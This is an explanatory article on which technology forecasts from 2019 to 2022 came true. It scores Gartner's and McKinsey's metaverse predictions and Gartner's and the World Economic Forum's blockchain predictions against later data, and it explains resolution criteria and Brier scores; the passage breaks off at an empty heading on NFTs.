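# Which technology forecasts of 2019 to 2022 came true, and what they teach AI forecasters

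## What was forecast, and what counts as being right?

A technology forecast is a claim about what a technology will do, earn or reach by some later date. Between 2019 and 2022, consultancies, technology companies and researchers made many forecasts about the metaverse, blockchain, 6G, quantum computing and language models. Some were for sums in the trillions of dollars. Many of the dates have now passed or soon will, so the forecasts can be checked.

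The metaverse is a set of virtual spaces where many people can meet, play, work or shop at the same time, and which continue to exist when any one visitor leaves. Some definitions require a headset, but Gartner (2022), a technology research and advisory firm, includes spaces that people enter through any device, including tablets.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, so no single bank or company controls it. Each new batch of entries includes a mathematical fingerprint of the previous batch, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks every fingerprint after it. Bitcoin runs on a blockchain, and so do stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers aim to keep their value fixed, usually at one US dollar.

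6G is the planned successor to 5G mobile networks. Engineers want it to carry more data with less delay and to sense nearby objects as well as connect devices. From 2019 to 2022 it was only a research effort, with a target date of around 2030.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1. In principle, these computers could solve a few kinds of problem, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number, far faster than ordinary computers using any known method. Qubits are prone to errors, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one error-protected logical qubit.

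A language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. With enough text and computing power, such programs proved able to answer questions, translate and write computer code. OpenAI released its model GPT-3 in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Four kinds of forecast

A market-size forecast estimates how much money a technology will generate by a given date. For example, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that metaverse activity could be worth $4 trillion to $5 trillion by 2030, counting shopping, games and advertising as well as uses in banking, manufacturing and training. Analysts usually produce such figures by multiplying the expected size of an existing market (say $10 trillion) by the share they assume the new technology will account for (say 10 percent), which gives $1 trillion. The market size often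 has decent statistics behind it, but the share is a guess, and a guess that is twice too high makes the forecast twice too high.

A roadmap forecast is a dated plan from the people who will do the work. IBM (2020) announced that it would have a 1,000-qubit quantum chip by the end of 2023. Fortune (2020) listed the planned steps as 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023. IBM had some power over the result, since it could spend money to make its prediction come true.

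Trend extrapolation continues a measured series into the future. A famous example is Moore's law, the chip engineer Gordon Moore's prediction in the 1960s that microchips would go on growing more complex at a geometric rate. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) explains why some scholars call it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip makers believed Moore, so they kept funding the research that proved him right. Other extrapolations don't influence their own outcomes this way. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded the old predictions of well-known futurists, put the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with lifespan rising at a roughly constant or slowing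 rate.

A probability forecast states the chance that a precisely defined event will happen by a given date. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body, regularly asks experts how soon someone will build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, within 24 hours. The experts answer with ranges of probability. Using the interpretation of those ranges that gives higher chances, the institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023) reports that the average chance of this happening within five years rose from 6 percent in the 2022 survey to 11 percent a year later, and within ten years from 27 to 31 percent. Because the event stays the same between surveys, readers can see how expert opinion changes.

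Each kind of forecast tends to come from particular sources. Market-size figures come mostly from consultancies and industry analysts, who sell advice about the future. Pollock and Williams, who spent several years studying Gartner, call such firms "promissory organisations". They also cite the explanation that promoters set early expectations high on purpose, to attract sponsors and get a subject onto technical and political agendas. Companies with roadmaps have similar reasons to set expectations high, since they want customers to commit early and may want a rival's customers to hesitate. Trend extrapolations tend to come from futurists and from researchers who already have a data series. Luu found that the weaker futurists picked out their few correct predictions and used them to sell the next round.

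Probability forecasts come from expert surveys and from platforms such as Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and build a public record of accuracy. That record gives forecasters an incentive to be right, but commercial interests can be involved here too. The firm evolutionQ, which works on the quantum survey, declares in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) that it sells products that protect networks against quantum computers. This is a reason to look more closely at how the firm chose its experts and worded its questions, but it is not evidence that the odds are wrong.

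### Why nobody can score many of them

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate old forecasts had been when they looked ten or more years ahead. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them, and the first reason he gave was loose wording. A 1980 forecast that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is harder to check, because wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so each reading puts the event in a different decade.

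Gartner's metaverse forecast of February 2022 has the same weakness, although its numbers are exact. The firm predicted that 25 percent of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026. Gartner's definition allowed any device, but its analyst also expected activities that were then separate to move eventually into a single environment. A teenager who plays an online game on a phone for an hour a day would therefore count under a loose reading, but under a strict one nobody would count until the single environment exists. Gartner also didn't specify in the announcement whether "people" meant everyone on Earth.

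McKinsey's estimate of $4 trillion to $5 trillion also circulated as "up to $5 trillion". An outcome of $1 trillion would make the range wrong, but it would be consistent with "up to $5 trillion", as would an outcome of zero.

A forecast can also measure the value that a technology "impacts" or "enables". If a blockchain carries a $100 payment and earns ten cents for doing so, an analyst can report either amount. Both figures are accurate if they are clearly labeled, but they differ by a factor of a thousand.

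Some forecasters leave out the date, which makes their forecasts impossible to score. Luu could not score the old predictions of Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders for this reason, although he thought their general vision was uncannily good, so a forecast that nobody can score may still have been wise. Other forecasters give a date and an exact quantity, but nobody collects the data needed to check them. Muehlhauser's example is a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15.

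Most forecasters also don't say how sure they are. Being right half the time is a poor result for someone who claimed 90 percent confidence, but is as good as claimed for someone who said 50 percent.

### Resolution criteria and verdicts

Pollock and Williams describe a Gartner analyst who reviewed his old slides at a conference, in front of more than 200 people. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80 percent of campuses by 2001. He asked for a show of hands from those who thought this had happened, and very few went up. He then changed the question, asking how many campuses now had a large share of hybrid or blended courses. A few more hands went up, and he told the audience that part of what he had predicted was coming.

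A resolution criterion is the rule that decides whether a forecast came true, and it works best when written down in advance. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advises question writers to define every term, name a public source of data, and say what happens if that source stops publishing. It also recommends a test, which Metaculus credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of whether a clairvoyant looking into the future could tell for certain that the event had or had not happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while a question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 passes.

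Even plain words can leave a forecast's outcome unclear. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example of whether Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, will expand to London. "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet about cultured meat on restaurant menus for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because nobody had defined "restaurant" or "regularly", and an arbiter had to decide.

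Few forecasters from 2019 to 2022 said what would count as being right, so anyone checking their forecasts now has to write the criterion afterwards and may be tempted to choose one that favors a particular verdict. Muehlhauser offers a partial safeguard by noting that even a vague forecast can be scored if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result. Kurzweil's record shows how much a score can depend on the criterion. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86 percent accuracy on 147 predictions, a figure that includes a dozen he called "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7 percent.

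Four verdicts are enough for the forecasts at issue here:

- **Met:** the event happened, as described, by the date.
- **Partly met:** a substantial part of it happened by the date, or the forecast holds on one reasonable reading of its terms and fails on another.
- **Missed:** the date passed without the event. A late arrival is still a miss, though the length of the delay is worth recording.
- **Not yet due:** the date lies ahead.

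We give no verdict on claims that no observation could contradict, and we judge each forecast as it was first published. IBM has revised its quantum roadmap since 2020, for example, but we judge its original target of a 1,000-qubit chip by the end of 2023, which it met with the 1,121-qubit Condor.

A single outcome does not show how good a probability forecast was. An expert who gave 27 percent to something that then didn't happen was not wrong. To judge the forecaster, one scores many forecasts together, commonly with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 27 percent scores about 0.07 if the event doesn't happen and 0.53 if it does, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

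### Forecasts for 2030

Many of the largest forecasts are for 2030, so their verdict is "not yet due". We can still check whether they are on track, because a starting value and an end value together imply a path. If a quantity starts at *V₀* and is forecast to reach *V₁* after *n* years, steady growth means multiplying it each year by (*V₁*/*V₀*)^(1/*n*).

Take an invented forecast that some market will grow from $100 billion in 2022 to $1 trillion in 2030. That is a factor of 10 in eight years. The eighth root of 10 is about 1.33, so the market has to grow by about 33 percent a year:

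| Year | Value on the implied path ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 |
| 2023 | 133 |
| 2024 | 178 |
| 2025 | 237 |
| 2026 | 316 |
| 2027 | 422 |
| 2028 | 562 |
| 2029 | 750 |
| 2030 | 1,000 |

If the market grows by the same percentage every year, it should reach about $316 billion in 2026, halfway through the period. This is a lenient checkpoint, because growth by the same dollar amount every year would put the 2026 figure at $550 billion.

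Now suppose that the real market in 2026 is $150 billion. The forecast is still not yet due, and it could still come true, but the market would now have to grow by about 61 percent a year for four years, almost twice the original rate. Anyone who goes on defending the 2030 figure owes an account of where the acceleration will come from. (There may be one. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly.)

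The two figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing. If the 2022 figure of $100 billion included every online game and the 2026 figure covers only headsets, the shortfall comes from the difference in definitions.

### The hype cycle

Forecasters can assume steady growth between two dates, or a very different path such as the hype cycle. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in 1995 as a curve of expectations over time that climbs steeply, collapses and then partly recovers. Gartner divides the curve into five phases.

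Gartner's hype cycle begins with the *innovation trigger*, when a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists. At the *peak of inflated expectations*, several success stories circulate, along with many failures. In the *trough of disillusionment*, experiments fail to deliver, interest wanes and some producers go out of business. Investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters. On the *slope of enlightenment*, companies learn what the technology is good for, and second- and third-generation products appear. Mainstream adoption takes off at the *plateau of productivity*. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Workforce Transformation, 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole cycle takes three to five years in many cases, and adds that some technologies drop out along the way.

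The vertical axis measures expectations, not revenue or users. An analyst who places a technology on the curve is making a loose forecast, since the peak implies disappointment soon and the trough implies recovery for whatever survives.

### What "transformative" means

A forecast can be met without the technology mattering much. A chip may reach its planned number of qubits and never run a calculation that anybody needed. A technology is therefore transformative only if it is widely used and has measurable effects on work, output or science. Such effects might be a change in how many people an occupation employs, more output per hour, or a discovery that researchers had failed to make by other means. A hugely popular video game would probably not have such effects, and an instrument that changes the work of only three laboratories would have them without being widely used.

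AI forecasters often reserve the word "transformative" for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Wide use with measurable effects is a lower standard, and ordinary statistics can show within a few years whether a technology has met it.

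## What happened to the metaverse?

In February 2022, Gartner forecast that a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026, and that year has now arrived. McKinsey's forecast, published in June 2022, has four more years to run. It put the metaverse at $4 trillion to $5 trillion by 2030 and said the average internet user would by then be spending up to six hours a day there.

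Both forecasts came out within eight months of October 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta and bet on the metaverse. No company spent more visibly on the idea, so much of the evidence comes from Meta's financial accounts and product decisions.

### Was a quarter of humanity there in 2026?

The world has a little over eight billion people, so Gartner needed about two billion of them every day. For scale, Meta (2026) counted 3.6 billion daily users in June 2026 across all its apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Gartner was predicting a metaverse with more than half that many daily users, each staying for an hour. (If "people" meant only people who are online, the target falls to about 1.5 billion, which doesn't change much below.)

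Under the narrow definition, only headsets count. Nobody publishes an audited count of headsets in daily use, but Meta's accounts put an upper limit on its share. Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes the Quest headsets, took in about $13.6 billion from the start of 2019 to September 2026 from headsets, software and everything else it sold. If all of that had come from headsets at $200 each, which is less than a new Quest has usually cost, Meta would have sold 68 million. That is about 3 percent of what Gartner's forecast required, even if none of them broke and nobody bought two. Other manufacturers would have had to sell nearly thirty times as many between them.

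Gartner's own definition allowed any device, so the fairer test includes phones, consoles and computers. The obvious candidate is Roblox, a platform where people, many of them children, build and play in one another's 3D worlds. It reported about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, who spent almost three hours a day there on average. Fortnite, an online game that has also hosted concerts, had about 45 million players on its record day in November 2023, according to its maker, Epic Games. Even if people who play both are counted twice, the two total less than a tenth of the two billion in Gartner's forecast. Other games would add to this, but reaching two billion would take about thirteen platforms the size of Roblox.

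Counting video calls, group chats and social media feeds as shared virtual spaces would easily bring the total to two billion people a day. But Gartner was plainly describing a change, and under that even looser definition its forecast was already true on the day it was published.

The verdict is therefore *missed*. The forecast was vaguely worded, but it was wrong on every reading that gives it any content.

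The same announcement also forecast that by 2026, 30 percent of the world's organizations would have products and services "ready for metaverse". This forecast can't be scored because Gartner didn't explain what makes a product ready. Gartner also warned organizations against investing heavily in any particular metaverse, saying it was too early to know which investments would last, and clients who followed that warning would have done fine.

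### How McKinsey got to $5 trillion

McKinsey's report *Value creation in the metaverse* uses the usual method for market-size forecasts, multiplying each industry's market size by an assumed share (Appendix B). McKinsey calls this share a penetration rate and took the rates from about 20 interviews with experts.

E-commerce was by far the largest item, at $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion, so about half of the total depends on one guess about how much online shopping will move into virtual worlds. McKinsey (2022) gave only the upper figures in its press release: $2.6 trillion for e-commerce, $270 billion for virtual learning, $206 billion for advertising and $125 billion for gaming. Gaming, the only use that already had hundreds of millions of customers, made up less than 3 percent of the $5 trillion.

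A small change in the guess changes the forecast a lot. If all online shopping in 2030 came to $10 trillion (a round number chosen for the arithmetic, not McKinsey's figure), then $2 trillion would mean that 20 percent of it happens in the metaverse, $2.6 trillion would mean 26 percent, and each percentage point would be worth $100 billion. In 2022 the true share was close to zero, and there was no series of past values from which to project it.

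The effect on the total doesn't depend on the size of the market. Keep everything else in McKinsey's upper estimate fixed, and change only the e-commerce rate:

| E-commerce penetration rate | E-commerce ($ trillion) | Total ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| As in McKinsey's upper estimate | 2.60 | 5.00 |
| Half of that | 1.30 | 3.70 |
| A quarter | 0.65 | 3.05 |
| A tenth | 0.26 | 2.66 |

Halving one rate is enough to push the total below the bottom of McKinsey's range.

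Even this table understates how wrong the forecast could be, because it assumes that the other rates were right. When a forecaster adds up many separate guesses, the errors partly cancel if some guesses are too high and others too low. But if people who were excited about the metaverse supplied all the rates in the same few months of 2022, the guesses were probably all too high. If every rate was ten times too high, the total is $500 billion. McKinsey's range of $4 trillion to $5 trillion extends only about 11 percent either side of its midpoint, and 20 interviews about a market that barely existed can't justify that precision.

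The figure of six hours a day looks even odder. If six billion internet users each spent six hours a day in the metaverse, they would spend 36 billion hours there daily. Roblox users spent about 40 billion hours on the platform in the whole third quarter of 2025. McKinsey wrote "up to" six hours, as it wrote "up to $5 trillion", so almost no outcome could prove either forecast wrong. But most people would read six hours as a rough expectation, which implies more than eighty times Roblox's average daily use in that quarter.

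McKinsey kept its estimate for at least a year. *Unlocking commerce in the metaverse*, published in June 2023, repeated that the metaverse could create $5 trillion in value by 2030, but mainly found that companies' metaverse projects often missed what consumers wanted.

### What happened at Meta

Horizon Worlds was the product closest to what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, described when he renamed the company. Users appear as cartoon figures, meet each other and visit worlds that users have built. It opened on Quest headsets in December 2021 and reached phones in September 2023, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta axes Horizon Worlds VR after losing $70 billion on metaverse*.

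The metaverse was small from the beginning. In October 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that Meta's Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. Meta had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end of that year, then cut the target to 280,000. Many multiplayer games that aren't called metaverses have more players.

Meanwhile the losses grew every year from 2019 to 2025. The figures come from Meta's published accounts, including its Meta (2026) results for 2025:

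| Year | Reality Labs revenue ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| 2026, January to September | 1.3 | 12.8 |

The revenue column matters more for judging the forecasts than the losses do. Companies often lose money for years on a product that is catching on, but its sales rise during those years. Reality Labs lost $67 billion from 2022 through 2025, and its sales in 2025 were about the same as in 2021.

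TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put Reality Labs' total losses at nearly $88 billion, which matches the sum of its quarterly losses from the last quarter of 2020 to the middle of 2026. Adding 2019, the first three quarters of 2020 and the third quarter of 2026 brings the total to about $101 billion.

Both figures cover more than the metaverse, though reporters often cite them as its cost. Meta defines Reality Labs as its virtual and augmented reality business, so the losses also include smart glasses and years of research on displays that overlay images on the real world. Meta doesn't publish a split, so Horizon Worlds and the headsets may account for most of the money or for well under half of it.

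Meta scaled back its metaverse business in 2026. It laid off about 1,500 people from Reality Labs in January, according to DesignRush's *Meta Reverses Horizon Worlds VR Shutdown Days After Announcing It* (2026). In February it closed Workrooms, its app for meetings in a virtual office, and stopped selling the business version of the Quest and the service that companies used to manage their headsets. Meta (2026) says it will support existing customers of that service until January 2030. Gartner had expected "immersive workspaces in virtual offices" to be one of the metaverse's main uses.

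Then, on March 17, Meta announced that it would remove Horizon Worlds from headsets. According to Road to VR's *Meta to Keep Existing 'Horizon Worlds' VR Experiences on Life Support*, Meta planned to take the app out of the Quest store on March 31 and end headset access on June 15, leaving a version for phones and computers.

Euronews' *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* (2026) reports that Meta reversed its decision to shut down Horizon Worlds in VR after barely a day. Many articles about the death of the metaverse leave out this reversal. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told users on Instagram that the company would keep Horizon Worlds on headsets because fans had written to say they were heartbroken. Meta promised only limited support, mainly for people already using existing worlds. It still planned to remove the worlds built with its newer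 software from headsets, as Luna (2026) explains in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*.

Meta didn't carry out the full removal as announced, so it is wrong to say that it shut down its metaverse in June 2026. But it would be hard to call the result a success. In September Meta confirmed that it would move most of Horizon Worlds to a new phone app, Horizon Create, where people make and play 2D and 3D mobile games with the help of AI tools. Luna found in November that the existing phone app was turning into a shop and control panel for headsets, with the virtual worlds near the bottom of the search results.

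Gartner predicted that separate virtual activities would merge into a single environment. Meta has instead separated them further, with games on headsets and virtual worlds on phones.

### What defenders can say

Defenders of the forecasts can fairly object that Meta is one company and that Horizon Worlds was never the whole metaverse. They can also point to phones without changing the terms of the forecast, since Gartner included phones from the start.

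Roblox's daily users grew by about 70 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, Roblox alone would pass two billion daily users around the middle of 2030, which would make Gartner's forecast about four years early. Very few things keep growing that fast for five more years, and a platform with so many young users would have to become popular with their parents. Still, people who think shared virtual worlds are a large and growing part of life, and that the mistake was betting on headsets, can cite Roblox's growth as evidence.

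These numbers are weak evidence that anybody's forecast was right. Roblox opened in 2006 and was already a large business when Gartner and McKinsey published their forecasts, and both firms were predicting something much bigger than the continued success of online games.

Headsets also still have some social use. Johnson (2026), in *Meta: Quest In-App Purchases Now Bring More Revenue Than Paid Apps*, reports that from January to September 2026 in-app purchases overtook sales of paid apps as the largest source of revenue in Meta's headset store. Much of this revenue comes from free social games such as *Gorilla Tag* and *Animal Company*, which people play largely to mess about with others. This is closer to the original idea of the metaverse than most of what companies have sold under the name. But it is a change in how a small market makes its money, and Reality Labs' total revenue for those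 nine months was an unremarkable $1.3 billion.

Smart glasses have been a consumer success for the division that Zuckerberg set up to build the metaverse. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that produces them with Meta, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025, several times the number for the previous year. But the glasses people are buying mostly take photos, play music and make calls. They don't let the wearer visit a virtual space or meet anyone there, so counting them as the metaverse would require a definition broad enough to nearly include headphones.

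Zuckerberg no longer describes the division's purpose that way. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that work on "personal superintelligence", the company's name for highly capable AI assistants such as its Muse agent, "is now also the focus of Reality Labs". Meta is still developing headsets and has announced a lighter model called Meta VR Glasses. It expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

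McKinsey's forecast was for 2030, so its verdict is *not yet due*, and nobody publishes a yearly figure for the metaverse's value that would show whether the forecast is on track. E-commerce is the part of the forecast to watch, because the total can't reach $4 trillion without it. For McKinsey to be right, people would have to move roughly a fifth of their online shopping into virtual worlds within four years. Meanwhile, the company that tried hardest to build such a world is rebuilding it as an app for phone games.

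Even then, analysts could disagree about which purchases to count. Someone might use a phone camera to see how a sofa would look in the living room, then buy it from an ordinary website. If analysts in 2030 count the full price of such purchases, McKinsey's number will look much more accurate than if they count only what people buy inside a virtual world.

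## Did blockchain deliver what was promised?

Blockchain is harder to judge than the metaverse because the word covered several products with very different outcomes. Companies bet on shared ledgers that would replace paperwork between firms. Investors bet on crypto-assets such as bitcoin, and on NFTs (non-fungible tokens), which record who owns a particular item, usually a digital picture. A smaller group bet on stablecoins as digital dollars. Forecasters often published one number for all of these combined.

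### What a ledger without a keeper costs

A single organization controls an ordinary database. When someone sends $50 to a friend at the same bank, the bank subtracts $50 from one balance and adds it to the other. Customers have to trust the bank, but the update is trivial and the bank can correct mistakes.

No central operator runs a blockchain, so its computers need a rule for agreeing on which entries are valid and which came first. Without such a rule, a person with $50 could send the same $50 to two people. In one classic family of methods, every computer sends every other computer what it has received, and an entry is accepted once more than two thirds of them confirm it. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, so ten computers exchange about 100 messages per round and a hundred exchange about 10,000. Bitcoin avoids this by making its computers compete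 to solve puzzles, which uses a great deal of electricity. It can process only about seven payments a second, while card networks process thousands.

Mistakes are also harder to fix. Nobody can quietly reverse an entry, so money sent to the wrong address is usually gone.

A blockchain is slower and more expensive than a database for the same job, but its users don't have to trust any one party to maintain the record. The extra expense is worthwhile when several parties need to write to one record and can't agree on who should maintain it. Otherwise, it is probably a waste of money.

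### Gartner's two figures for 2025

In mid-2019, Gartner (2019) forecast that the business value added by blockchain would reach slightly more than $176 billion by 2025 and exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030. That October, Gartner repeated the $3.1 trillion figure but said half of it would come by 2025. That half is $1.55 trillion, which is about nine times the earlier forecast for 2025.

The two figures conflict even if one was a yearly amount and the other a running total. If the yearly value climbed to $176 billion by 2025, seven years at that peak, from 2019 to 2025, would add up to only $1.23 trillion.

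The two versions also imply different growth rates, since reaching $3.1 trillion in five years takes growth of about 77 percent a year from $176 billion but about 15 percent from $1.55 trillion. A client planning a budget would want to know which of these Gartner expected.

Neither press release defined "business value", and the verdict depends heavily on what one counts. Sales of blockchain software and services are an obvious candidate, but market researchers disagree about their size. A listing from the research reseller GII, *全球区块链市场(至 2030 年)*, put the world market at $33 billion in 2025, growing to $393 billion by 2030. Another report sold through GII put it at about $3 billion in 2025, growing to $6 billion. The table compares several measures with Gartner's two figures. The interest row assumes that stablecoin issuers earn 4 percent a year on the money they hold, a round number chosen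 for the arithmetic.

| What one counts | Amount ($ billion) | Share of $176 billion | Share of $1.55 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain sales in 2025, lower estimate | 3 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Blockchain sales in 2025, higher estimate | 33 | 19% | 2% |
| A year's interest on stablecoin reserves | 11 | 6% | 0.7% |
| Market value of all crypto-assets, November 2026 | 2,080 | 1,182% | 134% |

Only the market value of crypto-assets reaches $1.55 trillion, and that is a poor measure of "business value". The price of bitcoin is what buyers will pay for it, which can double without any company becoming more efficient. Gartner's October release also tied the 2025 half of the forecast to "applications designed for operational improvement", meaning systems that make companies run better. The $1.55 trillion forecast therefore counts as *missed*.

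The $176 billion forecast is harder to judge. Customers can gain more from software than they pay for it. To reach $176 billion, each dollar spent would have needed to bring in about five dollars of benefit on the higher sales estimate, which is possible, but nearly sixty on the lower one, which is absurd. Nobody collected data on the benefits, so the forecast can't be scored, though the fate of the biggest company projects makes it hard to believe. The $3.1 trillion forecast for 2030 is *not yet due*.

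Gartner's warnings about the technology were a much better guide to what happened next than its forecasts of trillions of dollars. In mid-2019 it warned that companies would need to replace 90 percent of their existing blockchain platforms by 2021 to stay competitive and secure, and that buyers couldn't tell what blockchains added to their existing processes. In October it said that most company projects used only three of a blockchain's five elements: they had distribution, encryption and immutability, but lacked tokens and real decentralization. It expected this to remain the case through the early 2020s.

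### How the company ledgers ended

International shipping looked like a good place for a shared ledger because a container passes through exporters, ports, customs offices and shipping lines, each with its own records, many of them on paper. IBM and the Danish shipping company Maersk announced TradeLens in 2018 to put those records on a blockchain. By October 2020 two of Maersk's largest rivals had joined, according to IBM's press release *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers*. Both were to act as validators, helping to check the ledger themselves instead of relying on Maersk to do it.

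Maersk and IBM decided to close TradeLens anyway in late November 2022 (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2022, *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform*, Reuters). In its closing statement, Maersk wrote that it had built "a viable platform" but that TradeLens had not become commercially viable because it lacked the "full global industry collaboration" it needed.

The explanation is plausible, although a company describing its own failure was unlikely to blame its engineering. A blockchain can remove the need for a trusted record keeper, but it can't make competitors want to share their data or get small ports to change how they work. TradeLens needed nearly everyone to join before it was very useful, and an ordinary database run by a neutral company would have had the same problem.

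In 2017 the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) announced a blockchain-based replacement for CHESS, the system that records who owns which shares and settles trades. After years of delay, ASX paused the project on 17 November 2022 and wrote off A$245 million to A$255 million (ASX, 2022), or between US$165 million and US$172 million (The Block, *ASX cancels years-long blockchain settlement and clearing system project*, 2022). Its chairman apologized. ASX said the old system was still secure and performing well.

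ASX hired the consultancy Accenture to review the software, and Accenture judged it 63 percent complete, with no certain finishing date. Part of the problem was that ASX's requirements interacted in complex ways with the application and the underlying ledger, which made the system harder to scale, support and keep stable. This is the closest thing in the record to measuring the drawbacks of choosing a blockchain over a database, but it is weak evidence, because the review also blamed poor coordination between ASX and its supplier, Digital Asset, which causes big software projects of every kind to fail.

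A stronger argument against the design is that the Australian share market already had a trusted record keeper, ASX, so it didn't need a ledger that works without one. ASX held the licenses for clearing and settling trades, regulators supervised it, and investors relied on it every day. In 2023 ASX said its next attempt would not use a blockchain.

Gartner also predicted, on a web page for executives called *Blockchain Technology*, that by 2023 blockchain would support the movement and tracking of $2 trillion of goods and services a year. Nobody publishes that total, but the forecast was almost certainly wrong, because TradeLens, the platform best placed to carry so much trade, was due to go offline by the end of March 2023. In a testimonial on the same page, ASX's chief information officer thanked Gartner for helping the exchange understand what blockchain would do for it.

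Companies haven't abandoned blockchain ledgers. In February 2024 Gartner's *Emerging Tech* (2024) expected a few uses, such as tracking goods through a supply chain, to survive what it called the blockchain "winter". HFS Research's *HFS Horizons* (2025) described the field as "very much alive" but conceded that investment had noticeably slowed. That study rates firms that sell blockchain services, and the consultancy EY distributes an excerpt of it, so its report of slowing investment is probably more reliable than its optimism.

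In September 2019, Gartner made the broader claim that blockchain would have a "transformational" effect across most industries within five to ten years, that is, between 2024 and 2029 (Gartner, 2019). The verdict is *not yet due*, but blockchain has had no such effect in most industries in the first two years of that period.

### Ten percent of world GDP

The best-known blockchain forecast is older than Gartner's, and people were still quoting it between 2019 and 2022. In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when 21 technological shifts would happen, and received 816 responses. One of the shifts was that blockchains would store 10 percent of global gross domestic product (GDP). The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports that the average answer was 2027.

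Writers who quoted the 2027 date usually left out how the Forum calculated it. Respondents could answer "never", but the Forum dropped those answers before taking the average, so the date came only from people who believed the shift would happen. Some 58 percent of respondents expected it by 2025, but a minority who gave later dates pushed the average to 2027.

Even so, of everything on the list, only an AI machine on a company's board of directors got a lower percentage for 2025 than blockchain. The panel was generally optimistic. By the same year, 76 percent expected a transplant of a 3D-printed liver, and 91 percent expected a tenth of the world to be wearing clothes connected to the internet.

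How close has the world come? World GDP is now about $120 trillion, so 10 percent would be $12 trillion. All crypto-assets together were worth $2.08 trillion on 27 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Market Value Falls 3.74% to $2.08 Trillion on Nov. 27* (2026). That is about 1.7 percent. Even against the $80 trillion that the Forum used for world GDP in 2015, it would be only 2.6 percent. (Adding stablecoins on top would count them twice, since the total already includes them.)

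Comparing the market value of crypto-assets with world GDP is flawed, although the Forum did the same with the roughly $20 billion it gave as the worth of all bitcoin. GDP is a flow, the output of a whole year, while market value is a stock, the worth of what people hold at one moment. It is like comparing the price of every house in a town with what the town earns in a year. A fairer calculation would compare crypto-assets with all the world's wealth, which is several times its GDP, so the percentage would be even smaller. If the forecast is taken literally, to mean that a tenth of each year's output would be recorded on blockchains, the shortfall is harder to measure and probably larger.

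The total value of cryptocurrencies also moves too much to be a good yardstick. It passed $3 trillion on 22 September 2026, helped by nearly a billion dollars of forced buying in one day, according to *The Crypto Market Surpasses $3 Trillion* (Daodu, 2026). In early December it fell by $200 billion in a single day (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*). Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, linked that fall to fears that AI could break encryption, which could let thieves forge owners' digital signatures and spend their coins. By 6 December the total was $1.71 trillion, even after a day of sharp gains (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion*). The market was therefore worth between 1.4 and 2.5 percent of world GDP, depending on the day, although the way people used blockchains had changed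 very little over those months.

The forecast of the 58 percent who said 2025 is rated *missed*. The average forecast of 2027 is *not yet due*, but for it to come true, the market would have to grow about sevenfold from its December value in a little over a year.

### The NFT boom

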